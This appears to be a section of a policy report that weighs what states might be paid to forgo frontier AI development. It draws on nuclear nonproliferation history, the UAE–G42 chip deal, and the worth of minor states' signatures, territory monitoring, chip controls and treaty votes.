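The closest thing to such a bargain in AI involves G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. G42 wanted advanced American chips, but American officials worried about its ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 it had sold its investments in China.

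In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5bn in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. In May 2025 the governments announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. The UAE committed to align its national security rules with American ones, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as powerful as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

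None of these commitments ruled out developing frontier AI. The UAE promised to align with the United States and protect American technology, but it remained free to develop its own models. In September 2025, G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released a reasoning model called K2 Think. If anything, the deal made the UAE more likely to reach the frontier by giving it more computing power, though it also made the country more dependent on American suppliers.

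The UAE case shows what it took to move a rich country away from Chinese suppliers. The UAE's main bargaining strengths were its capital, its energy and the possibility of buying from China, and it also had to offer a lot of its own money. It would presumably have wanted more in return for a promise not to train frontier models, but nobody seems to have asked for one. The controls that Washington moved to tighten in November 2026 also concern who uses the chips.

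### Whether price followed capability

The nuclear cases give only limited support to the idea that capable states demand the most in return for restraint. The ratings of rivalry and dependence below are rough judgments.

| State | Capability | Rivalry | Dependence on the United States | Main inducement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2005–08 | Tested weapons | High | Low | Civil nuclear trade, without disarmament |
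| Ukraine, 1992–94 | Many warheads, but little means of maintaining them | High | High | Up to about $1.2bn, reactor fuel and assurances |
| Kazakhstan, 1992–94 | Almost as many missile warheads as Ukraine | Lower | Fairly high | Financial help and similar assurances |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs | High | Low | Reactors worth about $4.6bn, and oil |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | No way of making bomb material | High | Very high | Continued presence of American troops |
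| Taiwan, 1975–76 | An early programme | High | Very high | Little beyond continued protection |

India fits the claim best. It had the most usable nuclear capability, and no inducement could get it to disarm. South Korea and Taiwan fit too, since they had little capability and got little for giving it up. But North Korea got a much larger offer than its capability alone would suggest, and Kazakhstan asked for much less than Ukraine did, though the two had similar numbers of missile warheads.

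Rivalry and dependence explain more of what states received for nuclear restraint than capability does. As in Verdier's model, a state with a dangerous neighbour asks for more. If the state making the offer also supplies its protection or fuel, that state can threaten to withdraw them and needn't meet the full demand. South Korea and North Korea each faced a dangerous rival on the same peninsula, but Washington could threaten to stop protecting the South and had little to take away from the North. Capability still mattered, because a state with no prospect of a bomb would have had nothing to offer, but it seems to have had more effect on whether a state could bargain than on how much it received.

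These are only six cases, all well known because something dramatic happened, and their causes overlap. North Korea was more capable than South Korea had been and less dependent on Washington, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed. The inducements aren't fully comparable either, since nobody has put a price on keeping an army in South Korea.

For frontier AI, multiplying a state's odds of reaching the frontier by the value of getting there may overstate what some plausible entrants could demand for restraint. Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are American allies, and all of them buy American chips, as does the UAE. If the United States led an agreement, it might secure their restraint by threatening those ties and offering less than the formula implies. Such threats would be of little use against China, and they would give the other states a reason to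 become less dependent on the United States, as the temporary loss of access to Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

### How latency becomes leverage

Volpe finds that states with moderate latency have the most leverage, because a state has to make both its threat to build and its promise to stop believable. The historical cases show how states try to do both.

The most convincing way for a state to threaten to build a bomb is to build plants that can make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These plants cost too much for most bluffers, and they give scientists, companies and voters a stake in continuing the programme. A state can make its promise to stop more believable by closing plants, admitting inspectors or relying on foreign suppliers who would cut it off if it cheated. Each step towards the bomb strengthens the threat but leaves the state with more to undo later.

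In Volpe's account, North Korea was well placed to bargain in 1994, when it had recently become able to make plutonium and could offer only to freeze its programme. Once it had produced a lot of plutonium in the 2000s, even a freeze became burdensome and unattractive. Iran's programme was more advanced still by the time of its 2015 nuclear deal, which required it to give up almost two-thirds of its operating centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium, and to fill the core of a reactor with concrete. Hard-liners objected so strongly that the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had to step in to support the negotiators.

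Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, sets out similar conditions for using latency to deter an adversary, and adds that the stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable. On this view, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are well placed to do this, because they could make bomb material and few people think they are trying to build a bomb.

A statistical study by Jones finds that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire nuclear weapons, but also more likely to abandon a programme, because they could restart it more cheaply. A capable state might therefore accept a lower price for a promise that lets it keep its laboratories and engineers, but that promise would be less secure.

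AI has no obvious equivalent of the point at which a state can make bomb material. A large cluster of chips might come closest, but it is weaker evidence of intent than an enrichment plant because its owner can rent it out or use it for ordinary business. A government could build one mainly to improve its bargaining position and still recover much of the cost.

### Paying states to become dangerous

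Payments that rise with capability reward states for building it or pretending to have it, and pretending can be easy. Japan gave up very little by hinting that it might keep its nuclear options open. Saudi officials have threatened for more than a decade to match Iran's programme. Yet Volpe judged in 2024 that the kingdom had no real nuclear latency and got its bargaining power from oil, arms purchases and its ties to Russia and China.

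Granting one concession can also lead to demands for more. Volpe warned that if the United States supported Saudi enrichment, it would have to offer further concessions later to stop the kingdom from moving closer to a bomb, and that South Korea and others would want the same treatment. The agreement that Washington and Riyadh signed in July 2026 opens a path to US-supported enrichment in Saudi Arabia.

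*Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) argues that inducements are likely to work only before a country has built enrichment or reprocessing plants that would be difficult or expensive to give up. At that stage the state has few facilities to lose and few people whose jobs depend on them. The UAE and Taiwan both accepted American terms that ruled out enrichment and reprocessing. Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia were harder to persuade. Volpe thought larger packages were promising for Jordan and Saudi Arabia, but not for mature programmes like South Korea's.

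Volpe recognises that paying early carries a high risk of moral hazard, since any country could announce an interest in enrichment to be offered money for dropping it. It also means paying many countries that would never have started a programme. In AI, the best time to pay might be after a government has shown it can raise the money and recruit the engineers, but before it has taken delivery of the chips.

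Another reply is to cap the payment at what the state spent. A state that spends $4bn on a cluster, and can never get more than $4bn for giving it up, gains nothing by building one for the payment. But the cap would also rule out deals with the states whose restraint matters most. The 20% state in the earlier examples wants $200bn, which is far more than any payment based on the cost of its equipment.

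Payers can also limit the precedent a deal sets. Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for its tactical warheads only in a private letter, because it feared that other former Soviet republics would ask for the same. Ukraine's deal gave other countries little incentive to build weapons in any case, since none of them could expect to inherit an arsenal. Anyone paying for AI restraint would get part of the same protection by paying only for capability that existed before the offer.

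Penalties make it riskier for a state to build a programme just to be paid to give it up. Suppose a state could spend $4bn on a programme, hoping for a $20bn payment. With no penalty, the gamble is worthwhile on average if the chance of being paid is above 20%. If the payer imposes sanctions that cost the state $10bn whenever it decides not to pay, the chance has to be above about 47%. The sanctions would also fall on states that had built for their own reasons, and some of those might then refuse to bargain.

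South Korea and Taiwan show how well penalties can work against a state that depends on the country imposing them, but penalties are harder to use when the state can turn to another country. Volpe observed in 2017 that France, Russia and eventually China could offer nuclear technology without Washington's strict conditions, and that punishing allies would damage relationships the United States valued. The United States has more control over advanced chips than it had over reactors by 2017, but that control will weaken if China builds up its own supply and starts to export.

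## What the signatures of minor states add

Sanctions work poorly on a determined entrant that can buy chips, rent computing power or find political support elsewhere, and most of the places it might turn to are minor states. Their signatures could therefore be worth having even though their own restraint removes very little risk. The *coalition value* of a state's membership is what it adds by changing other states' behavior or the cost of enforcement.

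The signatures of minor states could matter much more if they had even a little influence on the states that pose the most risk. In the running example, restraint by 100 minor states with odds of 0.1% each removes half a percentage point of risk, while the two states with 20% odds account for two points. If the hundred signatures lowered those odds from 20% to 19%, they would remove another tenth of a point, a fifth of what the minor states' own restraint removes. If they lowered the odds to 15%, they would double the total reduction in risk. Minor states might have this influence through enforcement, reassurance, territory or votes, though the evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

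### Leaving fewer states to coerce

Scholars have usually explained the NPT either as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that each explanation needs the other. Most states joined willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union had to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers could manage it only because so few states had to be coerced.

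Suppose 30 states could build a bomb, coercing each one takes 10 units of resources, and the enforcers will spend no more than 60. If 25 states comply willingly, coercing the other five takes 50 units and the treaty holds. If only 20 comply willingly, coercing the other ten would take 100, so the enforcers give up. Some of the willing 20 would then probably stop complying, since they complied partly because they expected someone to stop their rivals.

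The theory also requires the enforcers to cooperate. If the United States had coerced its allies while the Soviet Union helped its own to arm, the United States would have borne the burden of enforcement and lost influence. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and imposed the sacrifices on other states. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman say the two governments changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became much more difficult allies.

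To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. If the superpowers were colluding, neither should have protected states the other was pressuring. In support of this, the paper reports that the superpowers pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty, responded to suspicious nuclear activity, and generally did not help or reassure governments that wanted the bomb.

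In Maddux and Macdonald's review forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti finds the pattern less regular than that. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. West Germany, the country Moscow worried about most, had already signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after 1979 for similar reasons. Nuti thinks both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. He attributes the 1960s change of policy mainly to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which made both sides keener to stabilise Europe, and less to trouble with allies.

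The theory may also apply less well outside the Cold War. Julia Macdonald points out in the same forum that it describes a world with two superpowers, and asks whether China would share the Soviet Union's interest in helping enforce the rules. The Quincy Institute warned in January 2026 that a three-way superpower arms race was pressuring abstaining states to arm, though it thought the superpowers still had good reason to cooperate.

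For AI, the theory gives little support to paying minor states. The enforcers' bill stayed low because few of the states able to build a bomb insisted on doing so. Adding a hundred states that could never build one leaves the bill in the example at 50, whether or not they sign. A minor state can reduce the bill only by making another state easier to coerce. If all hundred joined in sanctions, and this cut the cost of coercing each holdout from 10 to 8, the enforcers would save 10 in total, or 0.1 per signature. They should pay each state no more than that, and in return each would have to promise to enforce the rules, which is more burdensome than promising not to build frontier AI.

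### Persuading others to join

Even if minor states do nothing to enforce a treaty, a long list of members might persuade other governments to join it. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that governments are reluctant to give up nuclear weapons unless they expect others to do the same, so they look for signs that the treaty works. These signs are how many states have joined, how strong the inspections are, how effectively violators are punished, and whether members have cooperated in the past. Using archival evidence on Australia and Switzerland and data on when states joined, Kaplow finds that these signs explain the changing pace of membership better than American pressure does.

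This contradicts a common assumption that a treaty needs weaker requirements to attract more members. If Kaplow is right, strict inspections can attract states by reassuring them about their rivals, and a buyer might persuade more plausible entrants to join by spending on inspectors than by increasing the inducements. An earlier paper, Kaplow (2014), makes a similar argument about states that have already joined. Where cooperation depends on reciprocity, a treaty's past record should affect whether members keep complying, and data on violations of the nuclear rules strongly supported this.

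Verdier's study of NPT ratifications, by contrast, found no evidence that states become more likely to ratify as the total number of ratifications grows. Verdier included the running total to test whether holdouts felt pressure to conform. It had no noticeable effect in one version of the analysis, and in the other three a higher total went with slightly slower ratification. Ratification by a country's neighbours, weighted by their power, had a positive effect in all four versions, though the evidence for it was weak.

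Verdier's test of the effect of total membership is weak. The total in any given year is the same for every country, so the analysis has to compare different years, when much else had changed. The countries still outside in later years were also more reluctant, which would make growing membership look useless even if it helped. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, groups the explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, treaty benefits, and domestic politics, and finds that research has not yet settled which matter most.

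Still, the weak result for neighbours is more believable than a general effect of numbers. A Japanese government deciding whether to give up frontier AI would want to know what South Korea and China had promised. It would learn almost nothing from Saint Lucia's signature, because it was not worried that Saint Lucia would build a frontier model. Minor states' signatures therefore seem to offer little reassurance about development, although a neighbour's signature could offer more if that neighbour might otherwise let a rival use its territory.

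A long list of signatories may be more useful for what it reveals about the states that are not on it. Suppose 100 governments have no interest in frontier AI, ten are quietly interested, and six of those ten refuse to sign. If half of the uninterested governments haven't got round to signing, there are 56 outsiders, of which only 11% are interested. If 95 of the uninterested governments have signed, there are 11 outsiders, of which 55% are interested. Staying out is then a much stronger sign of interest, and whoever is offering the inducements has fewer states to examine.

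This benefit depends on signing being easy rather than lucrative. If a generous payment led five of the six refusers to sign without intending to comply, only one of the six remaining outsiders would be interested, and the five that planned to cheat would be members in good standing. Helping slow governments with the paperwork may be more useful. NPT members are supposed to bring a safeguards agreement into force within 18 months, but Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* puts the average delay at nearly ten years. In 1995 only 55% of members had a comprehensive agreement in force. Most of the late states had nothing to hide, which made it harder to notice those that did.

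A single undemanding treaty also reveals little about the states that join it. Kaplow imagines three states willing to accept different amounts of some policy. All three will sign a weak treaty, so their signatures don't distinguish them. If there are also two stricter treaties, one state will sign neither, another will sign one, and the third will sign both. Nuclear safeguards now work roughly like this. The small quantities protocols, full agreements and additional protocol described earlier combine into seven levels of inspection, counting no agreement as one.

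Kaplow scored each country on nonproliferation by its membership of 22 agreements. The United States fell from 27th in 1990 to 111th in 2010, although its score hardly changed, because other countries kept signing more agreements. It is hard to believe that 110 governments cared more than Washington did about the spread of nuclear weapons. For many of them, joining probably required very little. An AI treaty would likewise require little of a minor state, so its signature would be weak evidence of its intentions. The buyer would learn more from whether the state accepted an optional agreement to admit inspectors to data centres.

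### Closing off territory

The best reason to sign up minor states is what other people might do on their soil. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a small company in almost any country could afford that many.

The draft agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22, which may explain why its chip threshold is so low. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about a week for a run that requires approval and about two years for a banned one, while a thousand chips could finish the banned run in 12 days. A thousand chips would fit in one modest building, and a developer who wanted to avoid inspectors would look for a country without them.

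Suppose 20 countries remain outside the agreement, and each has a 20% chance of being willing and able to host a secret project. If these chances are independent, the developer's prospects depend on how many countries are still open:

| Countries still open | Chance that at least one would host |
|---|---|
| 20 | 99% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 0 | 0% |

Signing up the first ten countries barely inconveniences the developer, but signing up the last two removes more than a third of the danger. This gives the last few governments a strong bargaining position, because closing nearly every gap is worth much less than closing them all. With restraint, by contrast, each minor state's promise removes its own tiny share of the risk whatever the others do.

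A buyer could restrict the supply of chips instead of signing up countries. A handful of companies make advanced chips, and the draft agreement would track new ones from the factory and set a presumption against selling them to non-members. If this cut each open country's chance of hosting from 20% to 2%, the developer would find a host only 33% of the time, even if all 20 countries stayed outside the agreement. This is slightly better than the result of signing up 18 of the countries without restricting supply.

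Supply controls can't reach chips that companies sold before the agreement. Those chips are already scattered around the world, and the coalition would have to find them using customs records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence. Local police and customs officers can do much of that work more easily than foreign spies can. Countries that smuggled chips pass through can also help. Malaysia has little prospect of building frontier AI, but since July 2025 it has usefully required permits to export or tranship high-performance American AI chips. Dutch limits on sales of lithography machines are even more useful.

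The price of such promises depends little on a state's odds of developing frontier AI. The state with 0.1% odds would give up frontier development for $1bn. But if it earned $500m a year by renting computing power to foreign customers, a promise to stop renting for ten years would cost it up to $5bn. A government with no data centres might make the same promise for almost nothing, then regret it when a foreign company offered to build one. Scher and colleagues ask for less than a ban, since a member could keep its data centres if it let inspectors monitor them. It would lose only the customers who insisted on secrecy and some who disliked the inconvenience.

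A signature alone does not close off a state's territory, because some governments can't inspect every warehouse in their country and others might take a bribe. The buyer also has to pay for inspectors and customs training, which makes this kind of promise more expensive than it first looks. Even so, it can help close off territory, which a hundred promises not to train frontier models cannot do.

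### Votes and legitimacy

Minor states can also bring a treaty into force if its rules allow it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 2017 and needed 50 ratifications, which could come from any countries. It entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed states. It bans its members from having nuclear weapons or letting anyone station them on their territory, but the NATO countries that host American nuclear bombs have stayed out too. Supporters hope the treaty will make nuclear weapons less acceptable over time, and it may, but it has not removed any.

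The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the opposite problem. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and ratifications by other states bring it no closer. All 44 had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated the treaty. More than 170 states have ratified it, but Russia's withdrawal of its ratification in 2023 left nine of the 44 still to ratify, including the United States and China.

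The rule gave each of the 44 a veto, but it also stopped anyone from presenting an agreement without the main nuclear powers as a complete ban. The treaty has been useful in the meantime. It provides for 337 monitoring stations and laboratories in 89 countries, and most of these facilities already operate. Many are in states that could never test a bomb, so here too minor states have contributed more by hosting them than by their own restraint.

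An AI agreement could avoid both problems by borrowing the NPT's rule, which required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union and by 40 other states. If an AI treaty required ratification by the United States, China and most of the plausible entrants, minor states could add to the total but could not bring the treaty into force on their own.

Small states' votes can also matter later. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members had to decide how long to extend it. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the American delegation outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states in 1995 to make the treaty permanent without conditions. The head of the State Department's small Pacific islands office later recalled having more votes to deliver than any other office, and sending island leaders air tickets, hotel bookings and voting instructions.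 This must have been a very cheap way to secure useful votes. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 15-35* (2024), however, a reviewer argues that a recent book on American leadership of the nuclear regime understates how much coercion Washington used, especially at the 1995 conference.

The International Whaling Commission shows how unreliable a vote is when someone else can buy it. In 1982, after opponents of whaling had encouraged new countries to join, its members voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, just above the three-quarters majority they needed. Saint Lucia voted in favour. Japan then built support among small Caribbean, Pacific and African states, many of which received Japanese aid, and Saint Lucia changed sides. In 2006 the pro-whaling members passed, by 33 votes to 32, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary.

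A senior Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, said in 2001 that Japan relied on diplomacy and development aid to win support for its position on whaling. The Japanese government denied buying votes. Statistical studies have linked Japanese aid to votes for Japan's side, but this doesn't prove that aid changed any particular vote, because Japan helps many countries and some island governments have their own reasons to oppose limits on what they take from the sea. The declaration had no practical effect, because ending the moratorium required three-quarters of the votes. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A country rich enough to build frontier AI could also compete for votes and leave if it lost.

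Some political support requires no inducement. On 21 September 2026, as the United Nations General Assembly opened, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published the Finnish and Norwegian appeal mentioned earlier (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day the number of countries had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passed certain capability thresholds.

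The appeal concerned frontier models in general and did not mention superintelligence, and its signatories did not promise restraint. They still had more to offer than their chances of building frontier models suggest. Canada and the UAE are plausible entrants to frontier development. The Netherlands controls the most important chipmaking machines, Singapore is a major trading hub, and the European Commission can restrict access to a very large market. But the United States and China did not sign, and Britain, France, Japan and South Korea had not signed when the Finnish president's office published the text.

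The immediate effect was small. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, records that Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI that week, and that Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. Aguirre welcomed the appeals but wanted every country to license AI companies, hold them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous research and exclude firms that could not meet basic safety requirements. A group of non-frontier states could exclude such firms without anyone's permission, although only the larger markets would have much leverage.

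The appeal does show that a buyer need not pay for general statements of support, since twenty governments gave theirs for nothing. A buyer would do better to ask those governments what they would charge to monitor data centres, restrict exports or close their markets to violators.

Broad support might matter most if enforcement escalated to military strikes, which Scher and colleagues would allow as a last resort. A strike would be easier to justify if 150 countries had agreed in advance to allow it than if only Washington and Beijing had authorised it. But small states might be reluctant to accept such a rule, and their approval would do little to reassure the country under attack.

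### What a long list of members costs

The most familiar drawback of adding signatories is slower decisions. NPT members hold a review conference every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In 1990 a group led by Mexico blocked agreement because it wanted progress on a nuclear test ban. In 2005 the members spent almost three weeks settling procedure, which left little time for anything else. Such delays would be much more damaging in an AI agreement, where the rules might need to change several times a year.

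To deal with this, Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join but as few as possible to have a say in changing the agreement. This would keep decisions fast, but it would also remove much of what a minor state might have wanted in return for joining. A government with no vote will probably ask for more money or access. If minor states do get votes, they may use them for other purposes. According to a Finnish ministry cited by Telecompaper, the main message of the UN's AI summit in Barbados in November 2026 was good governance and sharing the benefits of AI more evenly. That is a reasonable aim for most of the world's governments, but it could crowd out the control of a few dangerous projects.

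Signing up minor states can also spread inspectors too thin. An agency with 300 inspectors and 112 members would have fewer than three per country if it divided them equally. If it assigned 250 to the dozen plausible entrants, each of those would get about 21, and the hundred minor states would share the other 50. The second arrangement is plainly better, but members that pay dues may object to an agency that spends most of its effort on a few of them, and those few may object even more.

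Worse, membership can make a dangerous state look safe. Iraq's secret weapons programme employed 7,000 people, and Verdier notes that Western inspectors missed it for nearly a decade. By Kaplow's count, nine states have sought nuclear weapons while members of the treaty. Kaplow also finds that among states pursuing nuclear weapons, those that had joined more of the relevant agreements were less likely to face sanctions or have other governments consider attacking their nuclear facilities.

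Other governments may have been right to treat these states more leniently, if the states' memberships showed that they were less hostile or easier to persuade. But a government that understood this could sign every available AI agreement to gain time. The finding on attacks also depends on including attacks that governments only considered, because too few were carried out for Kaplow to find an effect on those alone.

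The minor states' easy compliance could mislead other members too. If a treaty's record persuades states to comply, the treaty might benefit for a while from an undeserved reputation for compliance, but one serious violation by a plausible entrant would end that reputation. Publishing the plausible entrants' record separately would be safer.

Finally, paying minor states leaves the buyer less to offer others. With a fixed cost of $2bn each, signing up all hundred minor states in the example costs $300bn and removes half a point of risk. The same money would sign up 13 states with odds of 2%, if there were that many, and remove 1.3 points. To make up the difference, the hundred signatures would need a coalition value of 0.8 of a point.

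### When cheap signatures are worth buying

Territory is the most likely source of a coalition value that large. Suppose the leading states have stopped, and there is a 10% chance that some developer will look for a country to hide a banned project in. If it finds one, the project adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. With 20 open countries and no controls on chips, monitoring all 20 lowers that chance by almost half a point. A buyer who would pay $250bn to remove a point could spend up to about $6bn on each country. But if only ten of the 20 accept monitoring, each one's participation is worth just $1.2bn, because the developer can nearly always go to one of the others.

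Chip controls change this calculation. If they have already reduced each country's chance of hosting to 2%, monitoring all 20 is worth about $2.1bn per country, and monitoring only ten is worth $1.9bn per country. The buyer can then sign up countries one at a time, because the last few matter less. It therefore makes sense to control the supply of chips first and then pay for territory, starting with the countries that have plenty of electricity, existing data centres or a history of smuggling.

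If the leaders are still racing, a secret project in a minor state adds much less danger than it would if they had stopped, so the buyer should not pay much to prevent it. The buyer could still help countries register their large chip clusters and train customs officers. These measures are fairly cheap and would save time if the leaders later agreed to stop.

Signatures that commit a state only to restraint are worth collecting when they cost almost nothing, mainly because they make the remaining holdouts stand out. One short treaty that a minor state can join by sending a letter would be enough. The case for paying is stronger when a particular vote or ratification would make a binding rule possible, as in 1995, but the buyer should first check that a rival can't reverse the vote by offering more.

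A sponsor that pays minor states as soon as they sign can announce a hundred members within a year and may then lose interest in the difficult negotiations. If most of the minor states' benefits began only after the United States, China and an agreed number of plausible entrants had ratified, the sponsor would have little to announce before then. A hundred governments would also have a reason to press those countries to ratify.
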